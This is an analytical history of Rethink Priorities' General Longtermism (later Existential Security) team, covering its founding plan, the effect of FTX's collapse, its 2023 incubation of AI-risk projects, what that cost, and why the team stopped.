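# The end of Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team, 2023–2024

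## The General Longtermism team and its work in 2022

The General Longtermism team was a small group at Rethink Priorities (RP), a research nonprofit, that looked for ways to reduce the risk of human extinction and comparable catastrophes. It started work in early 2022. In spring 2023 it took the name Existential Security Team and shifted to launching projects to reduce the risks of AI. RP announced the new name in a strategy covering April to October 2023. The team gave up that work in December 2023. RP later described its members as working "under a new banner", and RP's website stopped listing the team. RP seems not to have announced the team's closure, so any account of how it ended has to rely on a few statements with known dates.

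### Rethink Priorities and its longtermist work

Rethink Priorities (RP) belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018 as a six-month experiment with $12,500 of their own money. When RP published its review of the year in November 2022, it had 58 permanent staff and expected to have spent about $7.5 million by the end of December. It studied animal welfare, global health and public opinion, among other things, and did about a third of its research projects on commission, mostly for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

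About 36% of RP's staff time went to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, longtermists mostly try to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. RP's Longtermism department grew from three people to 19 during 2022, counting temporary fellows and contractors. Twelve of them made up the AI Governance and Strategy team (AIGS), which studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. AIGS later became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists among RP's main launches of 2023. The other seven made up the General Longtermism team, which covered roughly everything else, though a fair amount of its work also involved AI.

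RP's leaders wanted such a team so that RP could help start new organisations. After several years of advising grantmakers, they had come to think that some promising fields had too few organisations able to use money well, and that research was often not in short supply.

### The founding plan

Linch Zhang, who had worked at RP since October 2020, began leading the team in January 2022. Its main purpose was to help create "megaprojects". Zhang defined these, in a review of the team's first year that Rethink Priorities published in late 2022, as projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk at scale by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A secondary purpose was to clarify "intermediate goals", the things that people who care about the long-run future should want the world to achieve within five to 20 years. The team would picture such an achievement and then work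 backwards to what somebody could start now.

The team planned to start mainly with project ideas. It would collect ideas that looked promising assuming an ideal founder, narrow them to five to ten by studying their feasibility, and then look for founders. To a lesser extent, it would start with people, listing capable founders it already knew and looking for a project that suited each one. RP could also take on the administration of existing organisations.

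All of this required a funder with a great deal of money, and in early 2022 the FTX Future Fund was one. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched that February, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and it was keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions annually. Rethink Priorities later wrote that it had set up the General Longtermism team "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund".

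By June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its open call had drawn more than 1,700 applications, but its attempt to get people to launch "massively scalable projects" had gone worse than its staff expected, and few founders had come forward from outside the existing community. The staff planned to try recruiting founders directly later in the year. This seems to support Zhang's plan, since the team hoped to fix the shortage of founders and worked-out projects. It was also an early hint that money might not be the main obstacle to megaprojects.

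### Choosing among the ideas

The selection work passed through several hands. Zhang began it, Max Räuker and Renan Araujo took it further, and Araujo finished it with Marie Buhl, who joined in August. Zhang called the real process "pretty iterative and messy". The cleaned-up version in the Rethink Priorities review runs like this:

1. The team gathered ideas from existing lists, from conversations with experts and from its own members. This gave a few hundred.
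2. It threw out duplicates, along with ideas that were too vague, clearly low in impact or unable to grow very large. Slightly more than 100 survived.
3. It settled on a set of factors and gave each a weight: impact at full scale, tractability, downside risk, cost, and whether this team in particular was well placed to help.
4. Buhl and Araujo, with some help from colleagues, quickly scored the ideas on those factors.
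5. The team then looked harder at the ideas with high scores, at those on which the scorers disagreed widely, and at any that seemed interesting for some other reason.

A model like this adds up guesses, so its ranking can only be as good as the quick scores and weights behind it. The team seems to have understood this, and it treated disagreement between scorers as a reason to investigate. That was a sensible guard against discarding an idea that one person understood better than the others.

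For the closer look, the team used "speedruns", each consisting of about ten hours of focused research on a single idea, followed by discussion among colleagues and with outside experts. It planned to do 20 and then take stock, but had done 13 when FTX collapsed. Those took about 130 hours in total, less than a month of full-time work for one person, and so were a very small part of the team's year. They also came late in the year, as three of the five people who did them had joined only in September.

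Some speedruns dealt with internal questions, such as which causes to focus on, rather than with projects. Rethink Priorities' list of the team's quick investigations included better protective equipment for pandemics, organisations to audit AI systems, and prizes for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Zhang planned to publish only some of the speedruns, partly because work done that fast was more likely to contain mistakes. The ranking model was almost ready to share by the end of the year, but Zhang thought it had by then become much less useful to others.

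### Research, new organisations and searches for founders

Several ideas went on to longer studies. Jam Kraprayoon examined whether mass deployment of air sterilisation, particularly with ultraviolet-C light, could cut the indoor spread of airborne disease, and found the case reasonably convincing. With 1Day Sooner, an advocacy group, he wrote a report on indoor air quality and extinction-level pandemics, with recommendations for funders. They also responded to a US Environmental Protection Agency request for information on indoor air, and Kraprayoon surveyed American attitudes to the technology with RP's survey researchers. Of the deeper studies in the Rethink Priorities review, this one made the most progress towards reaching people who could act on it.

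The other projects were more tentative. In April Räuker studied how people enter AI safety research and identified two recruitment schemes that seemed worth piloting, but he then moved to AI governance work and nobody pursued them. Buhl looked at ways of supporting independent researchers, such as an open-ended fellowship or an organisation to host them, and was still talking to possible partners at the end of the year. Ben Snodin finished a study of advanced nanotechnology as a possible cause area, which he had begun at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also worked with Buhl on a database of resources for anyone who wanted to continue the research.

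The team also helped create organisations. The most lasting was probably RP's Special Projects team, which gives other projects legal, financial and operational support. Part of its work is fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives money and handles administration for a project that has no charity of its own. Zhang had pressed for such a team because many good projects were stuck on operations, but credited Abraham Rowe, RP's executives and the new team's staff with structuring it and setting it up. When Special Projects opened for applications in July, Rethink Priorities was especially interested in longtermist megaprojects, such as refuges and early-warning forecasting. The General Longtermism team helped assess more than 20 applications. One early client was Epoch, which forecasts the development of AI.

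Araujo spent most of his time on Condor Camp, a programme to interest talented Brazilian students in longtermist causes. Its pilot took 13 university students to a workshop in Cusco, Peru. RP says the workshop lasted ten days, but the dates in Zhang's review, 29 July to 3 August, cover only six. Surveys before and after the workshop showed a considerable rise in the students' familiarity with effective altruism and AI safety, and in their interest in them. Three months later, at least seven had done something further, such as founding Brazil's first effective altruism university group, at the University of São Paulo, or reaching the final stages of competitive programmes. It is hard to know how much credit the camp deserves, because the organisers had picked students for achievements like medals in international science olympiads, and such students tend to do these things anyway. RP reported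 in November that the camp had secured money for outreach in Brazil in 2023, and it was soon looking for more.

Snodin's main project from April to September was EA Pathfinder, which he founded with Claire Boine to help people with five or more years of work experience move into higher-impact jobs. It offered career advice, coaching, mentoring, peer groups and introductions to employers. By the end of the year it had served, or was serving, 110 people, and it hoped to reach another 166 in 2023. Snodin had stepped back by then, and Pathfinder, too, was seeking funds. The Rethink Priorities review does not report how many participants changed jobs.

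The original plan depended most on the searches for founders. Zhang had wanted for years to see somebody build civilisational shelters, refuges in which a group of people could survive some of the worst catastrophes. The search led to grants for Tereza Flidrova, an architect in training who went on to help organise a weekend meeting on shelters, and for an engineer exploring whether the field suited him. Neither went on to lead a full shelters project, and Zhang found nobody else who was an excellent fit. Zhang wrote of "noticeably less progress" than hoped, and of a "mediocre-to-poor job" of bringing cheaper resilience projects into existence. The reasons given for the lack of a shelters team were a shortage of people with the right experience, too little of Zhang's own time, and the possibility that the job was easier than Zhang had thought and didn't need such an exceptional founder.

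Zhang also came to doubt that anyone should build shelters yet. Advanced AI seemed likely to arrive relatively soon, and longtermists had far less money than a year earlier, so full construction probably no longer merited funding. Preparing the plans still seemed worthwhile.

The early-warning centre went better. In March Zhang had proposed a forecasting agency that would watch for pivotal moments and alert people in time to respond. A reader known as Alex D, who had worked on intelligence about epidemics and cyber threats, responded enthusiastically, and the two met weekly for months to plan an organisation with the working name Farpoint. Zhang counted this as a tentative success for founder search. But Farpoint had no funding yet, and Zhang had found its founder through a forum post, which would be hard to repeat. Zhang also attempted a general system for matching founders to projects,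 but by Zhang's own account it produced nothing very interesting.

### What the year cost

From January to November 2022, the team spent about $721,000 and did about 54.5 FTE-months of work (one FTE-month is one person working full time for a month). That is roughly $13,200 per FTE-month, or $159,000 per year of full-time work. About $542,000 of the spending was direct cost, mostly pay, and the remaining $179,000 was overhead for Rethink Priorities' operations. The FTE figure in the organization's accounts includes some executive time, so the per-person figures are not exactly the cost of a researcher.

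The team averaged about five FTEs over the year, but it had only three or four members from February to August and reached seven in September. Its record is thin partly because it was small for most of the year and partly because hardly any project that begins in spring can show results by November. Zhang thought that nearly all of the team's real impact, if any, would come after 2022 and would need much further work by the team or by others. According to Rethink Priorities, the Longtermism department was not notably short of funds in 2022.

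### The collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

The Future Fund had recommended a grant of $700,000 for RP's research and projects on humanity's long-term prospects. This was close to the General Longtermism team's total spending over eleven months, though the grant was not reserved for that team. It is unclear how much of the grant RP received. RP had certainly received some FTX money, because its lawyers were soon looking into clawbacks, the recovery of past donations on behalf of a bankrupt donor's creditors. Rowe, Wildeford and Davis (2022) disclosed this on 23 November in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*,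 without giving an amount. They described RP as financially stable and planned no layoffs or pay cuts. They also acknowledged that three teams, including General Longtermism, had partly based their strategies on expected FTX funding "for Rethink Priorities and others in the EA community", and they had mostly paused further hiring for those programmes.

RP had always counted expected cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than other gifts, and in August its managers had run an exercise on what they would do if FTX's money disappeared. These precautions protected the payroll, and the General Longtermism team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023. At the 2022 rate, its four permanent researchers would cost only about $635,000 a year. But the precautions could not protect the team's plan for megaprojects, which needed hundreds of millions of dollars from other funders.

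Zhang estimated that the funds available to effective altruism had "roughly halved twice" since the start of the year. Part of the drop came from the fall in technology shares, which had shrunk other donors' fortunes, and the rest came from FTX. The estimate was a personal impression, not based on detailed modelling or conversations with large funders. Even a much smaller drop would have left too little money for most megaprojects.

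The team had already drifted away from megaprojects before FTX failed. Its members had found that small projects which looked cost-effective were much easier to come by than large ones, some of them preferred working on small ones, and outsiders had criticised the "megaproject" framing for unrelated reasons. By Zhang's account in the Rethink Priorities review, the team was focused on "somewhat scalable" projects well before November. The best ideas it had found needed millions of dollars, not hundreds of millions. FTX's collapse removed the funder the team had been set up to work with, and with it much of the case for having a separate team.

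At the end of 2022, Zhang saw two leading options. The team could continue researching and starting entrepreneurial projects, now chosen for cost-effectiveness instead of size, or it could merge into AIGS and do strategy research aimed at lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe. The reasons to continue were the modest cost of the best projects and the team's year of experience in finding them. The reasons to merge were the belief that advanced AI was coming soon and the fact that AIGS was already the larger team, with a clearer subject. Zhang expected to make the final decision after consulting everyone. Early in 2023, the team was still leaning towards new projects, and Rethink Priorities invited people who might lead a "Longtermist Incubator" to come forward.

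## The 2023 attempt to launch projects against AI risk

The team decided to keep starting new projects and to stay separate from AIGS after revisiting its strategy, which was its main work from November 2022 to March 2023. Its members spent about three months looking into other directions, but entrepreneurship remained everyone's first choice throughout. Rethink Priorities (2023) gave several reasons in the strategy it published in May. New projects could have a large impact, hardly anyone in effective altruism was helping people start them, and RP had strong operations staff who could support them. This work would also make RP's longtermist portfolio more varied, since AIGS was already doing policy research.

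In the same period, Ben Snodin took over as the team's leader from Linch Zhang, who had never really wanted to be a manager, did not feel unusually suited to it, and had less time for it because of health problems and other personal matters. Zhang stayed at RP to do independent research on longtermist strategy. The team also became the Existential Security Team (XST), a name its members thought described their work slightly better.

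### The May strategy and the June revision

The strategy covered April to October 2023. About 65% of the team's time would go to entrepreneurship, which meant finding good project ideas, finding founders for them and helping those founders get started. Another 25% would go to "strategic clarity research" on broad questions, such as what kind of effective altruism movement people should want. The team would keep the last 10% free for urgent opportunities and for projects that individual members were especially keen on. It also set itself some targets:

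- five detailed memos on project ideas by the end of June;
- one promising new project launched by the end of October;
- one piece of strategic research by the end of October;
- 11 public research or project-idea outputs by the end of the year, which could include the memos.

The team planned to try three ways of matching founders with projects. As in 2022, it would mostly start with project ideas and spend a little time starting with potential founders instead. Mike McCormick, who was gathering a group of entrepreneurs and executives interested in longtermist projects, hoped to hold a meeting in the summer, and the team wanted to bring its five memos. In the third approach, which was new, the team hoped to hire one or two "founders in residence" on contracts of three to 12 months to explore an area and come up with a project of their own.

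The team of four (Snodin, Marie Buhl, Jam Kraprayoon and Renan Araujo) kept to this plan for about a month. On 12 June, after a retreat, they dropped the strategic research and the flexible time to concentrate on incubation, and decided to launch only AI-related projects in 2023. Snodin explained that the incubation plan was very ambitious for such a small team, that most of the best ideas so far concerned AI, and that a narrower scope would let the team build expertise and contacts. Some AI projects also looked more tractable than they had a few months earlier, which Snodin later attributed to growing public awareness of AI risk.

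The team had begun drafting the strategy in February and acting on it in March, so it had two or three months of experience when it changed course. This makes the quick reversal look less erratic. Cutting two of the three kinds of work was probably right for a team of four. The drawback of restricting its work to AI was that the team moved away from pandemics and shelters, on which it had done some of its most substantial work in 2022.

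### Choosing the ideas

The team collected around 300 ideas, about four-fifths of them from people outside the team. Three researchers scored the ideas using a weighted factor model like the one from 2022, spending about two minutes on each. Rethink Priorities' web page for the programme, *Existential Security Incubation*, lists two criteria that the 2022 model lacked: neglectedness and how easily someone could run a pilot.

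Next, the team asked one or two trusted people in each field to comment on the highest-scoring ideas. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. All this took about 100 hours.

On 21 June the team published 20 of the ideas, leaving out some promising ones that were confidential, sensitive or especially risky. By subject, 11 of the 20 dealt only with AI and five with biological threats. Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* picks out five as especially promising, including these:

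- **Security at AI companies.** A project could steer leading security specialists towards the top AI companies, to make it harder for anyone to steal powerful models.
- **Careers in AI policy.** The team thought that government jobs could matter a great deal for AI policy and that too few programmes prepared people for them. Most existing programmes served people already close to applying, so there was room for one aimed at undergraduates.
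- **Markets for protective technology.** Companies that make germ-killing ultraviolet lamps had few customers and unsteady demand. Somebody could look for new buyers, perhaps in factory farming, to help the technology get cheaper before a pandemic.

Based on its experience in late 2022, the team estimated that there was about a 40% chance it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of work.

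In a review published in December 2023, Snodin wrote that the weighted factor model used to score projects no longer seemed the best choice. When a reader asked why, Snodin gave some quick reasons. As far as Snodin could remember, the results had not differed much from the team's first intuitions, and the scorers had known little about what each project would involve. Snodin had also come to think that people at the centre of the AI risk field have so much context that their views are very helpful, even allowing for bias and groupthink. Deciding what to do, or what sort of founder should do it, seemed to require a deep understanding of the project and its field. Snodin thought it would have been better to study those central people's views closely. The team could also have built up knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US AI policy, before considering specific ideas.

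The most serious of these problems seems to be that the scorers knew little about the projects. Nobody can learn much about a project in two minutes, and even longer investigations missed things. At least once, the team thought it had examined an area fairly thoroughly and found a large gap, then later learned that plenty of people were already working there. The scores' match with intuition is weaker evidence of a flaw, since the intuitions may have been good.

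The one idea that led to an outside founding team, AI policy careers, was in the published top five. This is only weak evidence for the method, because the team chose what to pursue partly from its own ranking. The scoring took a hundred hours, only about 2% of the labour that went into incubation by December. Researchers later spent more time on ideas that they eventually decided were not worth launching.

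### The proposal for a crisis planning group

Soon after publishing the list, Rethink Priorities (2023) named the three ideas on it that the team most wanted to investigate further: AI policy careers, better technology for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, and a unit to plan for crises. The crisis-planning idea became a written proposal, which Buhl published in December, after the team had decided to move away from incubation.

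Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal* describes a small group that would work out how the AI situation might change over the next five years or so, and how organisations concerned with AI risk should prepare. Buhl's examples included strong evidence that human-level AI was less than a year away, a war between the United States and China, and a scandal or change of administration that left the US government unable to regulate advanced AI. For each scenario, the group would work out the best response, ask organisations how they would respond, and look for recurring gaps. It might also run simulation exercises so that leaders could practise making decisions under pressure and get to know each other.

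Buhl thought this work was probably undersupplied because it would benefit the whole field more than any single organisation. A pilot with two people spending a month on one scenario would cost about $16,000 in salaries.

Still, Buhl was only "moderately excited" about the project and did not strongly recommend it. She thought that the people best able to run it could probably do something more useful, that others had already done a fair amount of this kind of thinking, and that it would be hard to get busy leaders to take part. She was about as keen on some variants, such as persuading governments to prepare for AI crises or keeping a pool of people ready to help in one. ALERT, an earlier attempt to create such a pool, had looked for a founder in 2022 but never got going.

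Buhl had spent only about 20 hours on the research, and she published this proposal because it was nearly finished, not because it was the team's best idea. It is a fair example of how far a promising idea could get without a founder.

### Finding founders

Of the roughly 300 ideas, the team seriously considered 19. (These were probably not just the published list, which included biosecurity projects outside the new focus and omitted confidential ideas.) The team took four to founder search, and one of them got a founding team. It ran a full, formal search for only one of the four, the programme on AI policy careers.

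Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for one full-time founder or two part-time ones, with a deadline of 25 September. The founders would begin with a cheap pilot, such as a policy competition on a university campus. Full-time pay would be $4,500 to $6,500 a month. RP promised initial funding, research help and operational support, and the project could become independent if the pilot went well. RP asked for motivation to reduce extreme risks from AI, but listed familiarity with US policy only as desirable.

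Snodin's review doesn't name the founders, but *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, a grant application on the charitable funding website Manifund, identifies them as Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena. Joseph had founded a university-based charity that raised $300,000 over three years. Saxena was a lawyer with a doctorate who had worked on climate and nuclear law and for a legal software start-up. Both had entrepreneurial experience, but the application mentions no previous work in US policy for either of them. This fits Snodin's remark that few candidates had the skills the team would ideally have wanted, such as detailed knowledge of US policy careers. The two had never worked together, which the application listed as a risk.

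They were due to start in January 2024 and spend four to six months designing and running a pilot. Snodin put the starting funding at about $65,000. The Manifund application describes a $25,000 grant for venues, logistics and other expenses, and a guarantee from RP of up to $50,000 for salaries and support, which RP hoped to recover from other donors. It is unclear how these sums fit with Snodin's figure.

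The $25,000 grant is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the project, because Araujo both wrote the application and awarded the grant. Araujo's team had also come up with the idea, and Araujo would help oversee the programme. Araujo disclosed these roles and argued that being involved would make it easier to steer the project well. Manifund lists the grant as active but gives no results from the pilot, including whether any students went on to policy jobs.

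The other founder-matching experiments produced little. In December, Snodin listed approaches the team had not tried, including founders in residence and a serious effort to find outstanding founders and build projects around them. The review does not mention McCormick's meeting.

### The project run in-house

The team's other main result was an AI advocacy project that grew out of the incubation research, which the team had been running itself since June. The project took about 0.4 FTE-years, or roughly five months of one person's full-time work. Snodin believed it had helped AI advocacy efforts but did not name it, describe its activities or say how anyone had measured its effect, so outsiders can't check the claim.

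For this project, the team did the work itself instead of looking for founders. It was under way within a few months, while the project that needed outside founders had still not begun by December.

### Results against the targets

The most important target was to launch one project by the end of October. By the time Rethink Priorities (2023) applied for money to hire a founder in residence, the deadline had moved to the end of November. The founding team was due to start in early January, so Snodin reasonably counted the target as very likely met, though a couple of months late.

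Snodin considered the team's other goals quite ambitious and wrote that it had deprioritized or fallen behind on them. The team deliberately abandoned the strategic research in June. It probably did not have five strong memos by the end of that month either, since it still reported afterwards that it had found "at least two ideas" it was excited to help launch.

Snodin mentioned only two of the 11 public outputs (the list of 20 projects and the crisis planning proposal) and a forthcoming proposal for attracting lawyers to AI governance. The only notes under existential security on Rethink Priorities' website are the same two and an overview of AIGS's work. That would leave the team far short of 11, unless it also counted research it had published before April.

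### What a launch cost

Between 1 April and 1 December, RP put about 2.5 FTE-years into incubation, excluding the advocacy project. Three members of the team worked on it for all eight months and Araujo for about seven, and roughly one person from RP's Special Projects team helped from August. That adds up to about 2.9 FTE-years, of which 0.4 went to the advocacy project.

The result was one outside launch. At that rate, Snodin estimated that five people with similar skills working full time for a year would launch about two projects (5 person-years ÷ 2.5 per launch = 2). Snodin called the estimate "very rough". It rests on a single launch, so a second founding team would have doubled it, and a failed search would have reduced it to zero. A more experienced team might have worked faster the second time, but the estimate leaves out the support that the founders would need from January and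 counts any project that starts as a success.

Snodin did not publish a cost per launch, but a rough estimate is possible from the team's earlier accounts. Based on figures from Rethink Priorities (2022), an FTE-month cost about $13,200 in 2022, so 30 FTE-months would cost roughly $397,000. Adding the $65,000 set aside for the new project brings the cost of one launch to about $460,000. If the advocacy project counts as a second launch, the total rises to about $525,000, or a little over $260,000 per launch.

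RP's 2023 accounts support a similar figure. Rethink Priorities (2023) expected to spend about $11.4 million that year with about 70 full-time-equivalent staff, or about $163,000 per FTE-year. At that rate, the launch would have cost about $470,000. RP also attributed 10% of its spending, or about $1.1 million, to existential security. That is much more than the launch cost, but it covers the whole year and would include the months of planning, the advocacy project and presumably Zhang's separate research.

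Most of the launch's cost was staff time. RP spent about six times as much on choosing the idea and finding the founders as it set aside for them to start work.

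## Why the team stopped, and the part money played

Rethink Priorities changed its public account of the team's plans over about five weeks. On 15 November 2023, it published its tentative plans for 2024, which included helping to launch new projects to reduce existential risk from AI. Nothing in them suggested that the team was about to change its approach.

Peter Wildeford, RP's co-CEO, also appealed for donations that giving season. His appeal cites the November plans, so it can't have come out before them. He wrote that the team had spent the year looking for outside founders and was "now pivoting to running those projects in-house instead" (Rethink Priorities, 2023). This doesn't necessarily contradict the November plans. A team that runs its own projects still has to launch them, and RP may have drafted its organisation-wide plans weeks before publishing them.

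Snodin gave the fullest explanation on 19 December. He wrote that the team would look at other ways of supporting important projects, such as running them in-house, "while the team considers its next steps". He described a change of method rather than a closure, and his account was vaguer than Wildeford's. Snodin was also stepping back from his role, but he said this hadn't driven the change.

Snodin said that his views were personal, that he held most of them with low confidence, and that colleagues might disagree. But Wildeford and the other three members of the team gave him feedback on the post, so a serious factual mistake seems unlikely.

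His main reasons for stopping were that money was harder to get than he had expected, AI projects were harder to incubate than others, and the pool of founders was weaker than he had thought. He did not blame poor results. The team was about to launch the one project it had promised, and its slow pace had only slightly or moderately lowered his confidence that it could do this kind of work.

### RP's finances in 2023

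In July 2023, Rethink Priorities (RP) asked for $15.1 million to carry out its plans through the end of 2024, including $2.5 million for existential security. That was well above the roughly $11.4 million RP spent in all of 2023, so the figures were probably whole budgets with room for growth, not funding gaps. If the $2.5 million was for 2024 alone, the team was hoping to more than double the roughly $1.1 million RP spent on existential security in 2023, just five months before it gave up incubation. The team had managers with time to spare and described money as "the key bottleneck" to hiring.

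By November, RP was describing a much smaller gap. It expected to take in about $11.7 million for the year, slightly more than it spent, and to finish with assets of about $10.3 million, enough to cover almost 11 months of spending at the same rate. It was several hundred thousand dollars short of what its 2024 plans required. It wanted about $500,000 from funders other than Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, if it didn't grow, and up to $1.4 million from them if it grew by about 15%. These targets assumed that RP would still hold a year's reserves at the end of 2024.

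With those accounts, RP was not about to run out of money. But Wildeford sounds much more worried in his appeal, calling it "a fight for RP to survive the way I want it to". He feared RP would lose its intellectual independence and the research that no client would pay for. He was asking smaller donors for at least $110,000 in total, and had about $25,000 so far.

RP's larger difficulty was that only a quarter of its revenue was unrestricted, meaning RP could spend it as it liked. Wildeford explained that large funders often wait for work to mature, so RP relied on smaller, unrestricted gifts to try out new ideas. Incubation was new and had not yet completed a launch, so it probably had to compete for unrestricted money with RP's other experiments, such as its research comparing causes.

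The appeal included no request for money to continue incubation, only $15,000 to write up what the team had learned from its year of trying, including what had become of the 20 published ideas. That evaluation is not among the existential security posts listed on RP's website, so RP doesn't seem to have published it. It is unclear whether anyone gave the $15,000. Snodin's post covers some of the same material, and he offered to discuss sharing more detailed internal reviews with people interested in doing similar work.

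### What funders doubted

Snodin found the funding situation much worse than he had expected, even after allowing for the changes since mid-2022, which included the FTX collapse. Funders set a higher bar, took longer to decide and were more sceptical about incubation than he had realised. Kraprayoon recalled that when the team was collecting ideas, it hadn't been clear whether AI safety was short of money, people or ideas.

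Tight funding made incubation less useful as well as harder to pay for. If funders can't support all the good projects that already exist, a new one will partly compete with them. Snodin also found it hard to raise money to give founders financial security or to hire people with more entrepreneurial experience. If the team had continued, it would have had to spend more time fundraising and might still have had to shut down. He acknowledged that the team had not tried every possible funder.

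Snodin reported that funders weren't sure the field needed more projects, as opposed to help for existing ones, and that they thought founders might do better with their own ideas than with somebody else's. They also didn't find the team's experience especially compelling. They thought the hardest part of incubation might be finding very strong founders, which this team might not be unusually good at. Snodin added that the funders he spoke to didn't feel they had thought very deeply about the value of incubation.

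The doubts about the team seem reasonable. Its members had one to five years' experience working on existential risk, and Snodin described them as relatively junior. They had some experience starting projects, as did Wildeford, who oversaw them, but finding and supporting founders for other people's projects was fairly new to them.

Snodin's "difficult funding environment" therefore covers both a general shortage of money and funders' doubts about this kind of work by this team. More money in the field would not necessarily have resolved those doubts.

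The one project the team launched gives some further evidence that money was scarce. In the grant application on Manifund, Araujo wrote that other grantmakers couldn't provide money before the project's January start, and that RP had limited capacity to pay for all of it. This evidence isn't independent of Snodin's account, but Araujo was justifying one grant rather than explaining the team's decision.

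### Two requests on Manifund

The team had also asked for money for itself on Manifund, where anyone can read and comment on applications. In one request, Rethink Priorities (2023) sought funds for a research fellow to spend three to five months investigating AI projects and helping to find founders. A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, was surprised that this would cost $61,000. Snodin replied that fellows earned $69,000 a year, or $28,750 for five months. The rest was for taxes, travel, equipment, management and operations, plus extra money to keep a good fellow on for longer.

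In the other request, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for money to hire a founder in residence for 12 months. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, was interested in the team's approach but questioned whether hiring founders in residence worked. Chen had met a few, usually at venture capital firms, but knew of no breakout technology start-up that had begun that way. Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, had once accepted founders without ideas, and that seemed to have gone badly. Chen mentioned Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, as a possible counterexample because it seemed to do fine by choosing people first and then giving them ideas. Chen also wanted to know whom RP would hire.

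Snodin answered that longtermist projects might differ from for-profit ones, and that testing the model was better than theorising further. He did not feel free to share any names, but at least one promising person had expressed interest.

Chen's evidence is only suggestive, since a charity can do a lot of good without growing like a successful technology company. But Snodin, in reply, argued for running a trial without giving donors much reason to expect it to succeed. Before a project exists, donors have to judge it mostly by its founder.

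It is unclear whether either request raised any money. The team never hired a founder in residence, and it doesn't seem to have hired the fellow, since Snodin doesn't mention one when describing the labour that went into incubation.

### Whether AI projects suited an incubator

Snodin's second reason followed from the team's decision in June to work only on AI. He still thought that decision was right, but it made incubation harder. Many AI projects have no product to sell and take a long time to show whether they are working, so ordinary business experience is less useful. Their founders need to know the field and the people in it, and to care a great deal about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do unusual harm. The experienced entrepreneurs the team had been interested in recruiting, who had little exposure to effective altruism, seemed much less suited to such projects.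 The team was also comparatively weak on AI.

Another difficulty was that many of the ideas didn't need a new organisation. A new research agenda, for example, may only need an existing team to take it up. An anonymous commenter on Snodin's post argued that larger think tanks could probably start AI safety projects more effectively, because a small team has to assemble its own contacts, staff, money, expertise and reputation. The team's experience gives this some support, since the advocacy project it ran in-house had got going faster than the one for outside founders, but this compares only two projects. Existing organisations also have their own priorities, and a good idea that they all turn down still needs a founder.

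Another commenter thought founding an AI policy research and advocacy organisation was an obvious win, and asked how many ideas nearly that good were left. Snodin guessed there were lots, if each had a well-suited founding team with proper support, though he thought that might be "quite a high bar". His second reason therefore depends partly on his third, the shortage of founders.

### Whether there were enough founders

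The evidence for a shortage of founders is thin. It comes largely from the team's single full search, though the team also got fewer good leads than Snodin had expected from places like 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He felt especially unsure about this reason for stopping. He noted that the team hadn't been able to offer founders much financial security, which might have put off some of the most experienced people. If so, a lack of money caused part of the apparent shortage.

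His post also contains evidence to the contrary. Several exciting potential founders, already well connected in the field, asked the team for help unprompted. The team couldn't offer them much, and Snodin admitted that it didn't try very hard. One would expect a team short of founders to pursue them. Perhaps they had their own ideas and didn't fit a process that began with the team's list. That would support the funders' worry about giving founders somebody else's idea.

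Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) offers another possible explanation for a weak pool. Kidd argued that the field drives talented would-be founders away by giving researchers and prolific writers more status. Kidd had founded an AI safety organisation, and so had an interest in this conclusion, and acknowledged having less evidence than would be ideal. If Kidd is right, a small team could hardly have fixed the problem in eight months.

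The team mostly tested one version of incubation, which started with ideas instead of people. It did not train a group of possible co-founders together, as Charity Entrepreneurship does, put much effort into courting a few especially promising people, or try to bridge the cultural gap between effective altruists and conventional entrepreneurs. Its difficulties are therefore much weaker evidence about these other methods, which Snodin still thought might be promising. He often advised people thinking of starting an incubator to get more experience of founding things themselves first.

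### How much money explains

Snodin attributed the decision partly to tight funding, which he said reduced the likely benefits of continuing. He did not say that the team had run out of money or that RP's leaders had ordered it to stop.

The timing suggests that money may have mattered more directly. A year earlier, the team had enough money to last until the end of 2023, and it changed course in the last weeks of that year. RP had little unrestricted money to extend the team's work. Nobody at RP seems to have publicly connected these facts, so the link is an inference.

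However, Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities general support 2024* (2024) describes a $2.1 million grant for several of RP's programmes, including existential security. It is unclear how much was for that programme, or whether any was for the team's remaining members. Still, RP's largest funder evidently had not ruled out the whole area, which fits Snodin's report that funders were sceptical about incubation in particular.

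Lack of funding was probably the most important of the three reasons, because it also made founders harder to attract. With more money, the team could have offered them better terms and kept going into 2024. But it would still have been relatively weak on AI, and many of its ideas would still have suited existing organisations better.

### Whether funding improved

Snodin expected funding for projects against AI risk to improve significantly in "roughly 1-2 years", or by about the end of 2025, and it did. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year.

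Other funders grew too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives a rough estimate of $350 million for 2026.

At least some decisions also became faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety just 12 days after the first conversation about it.

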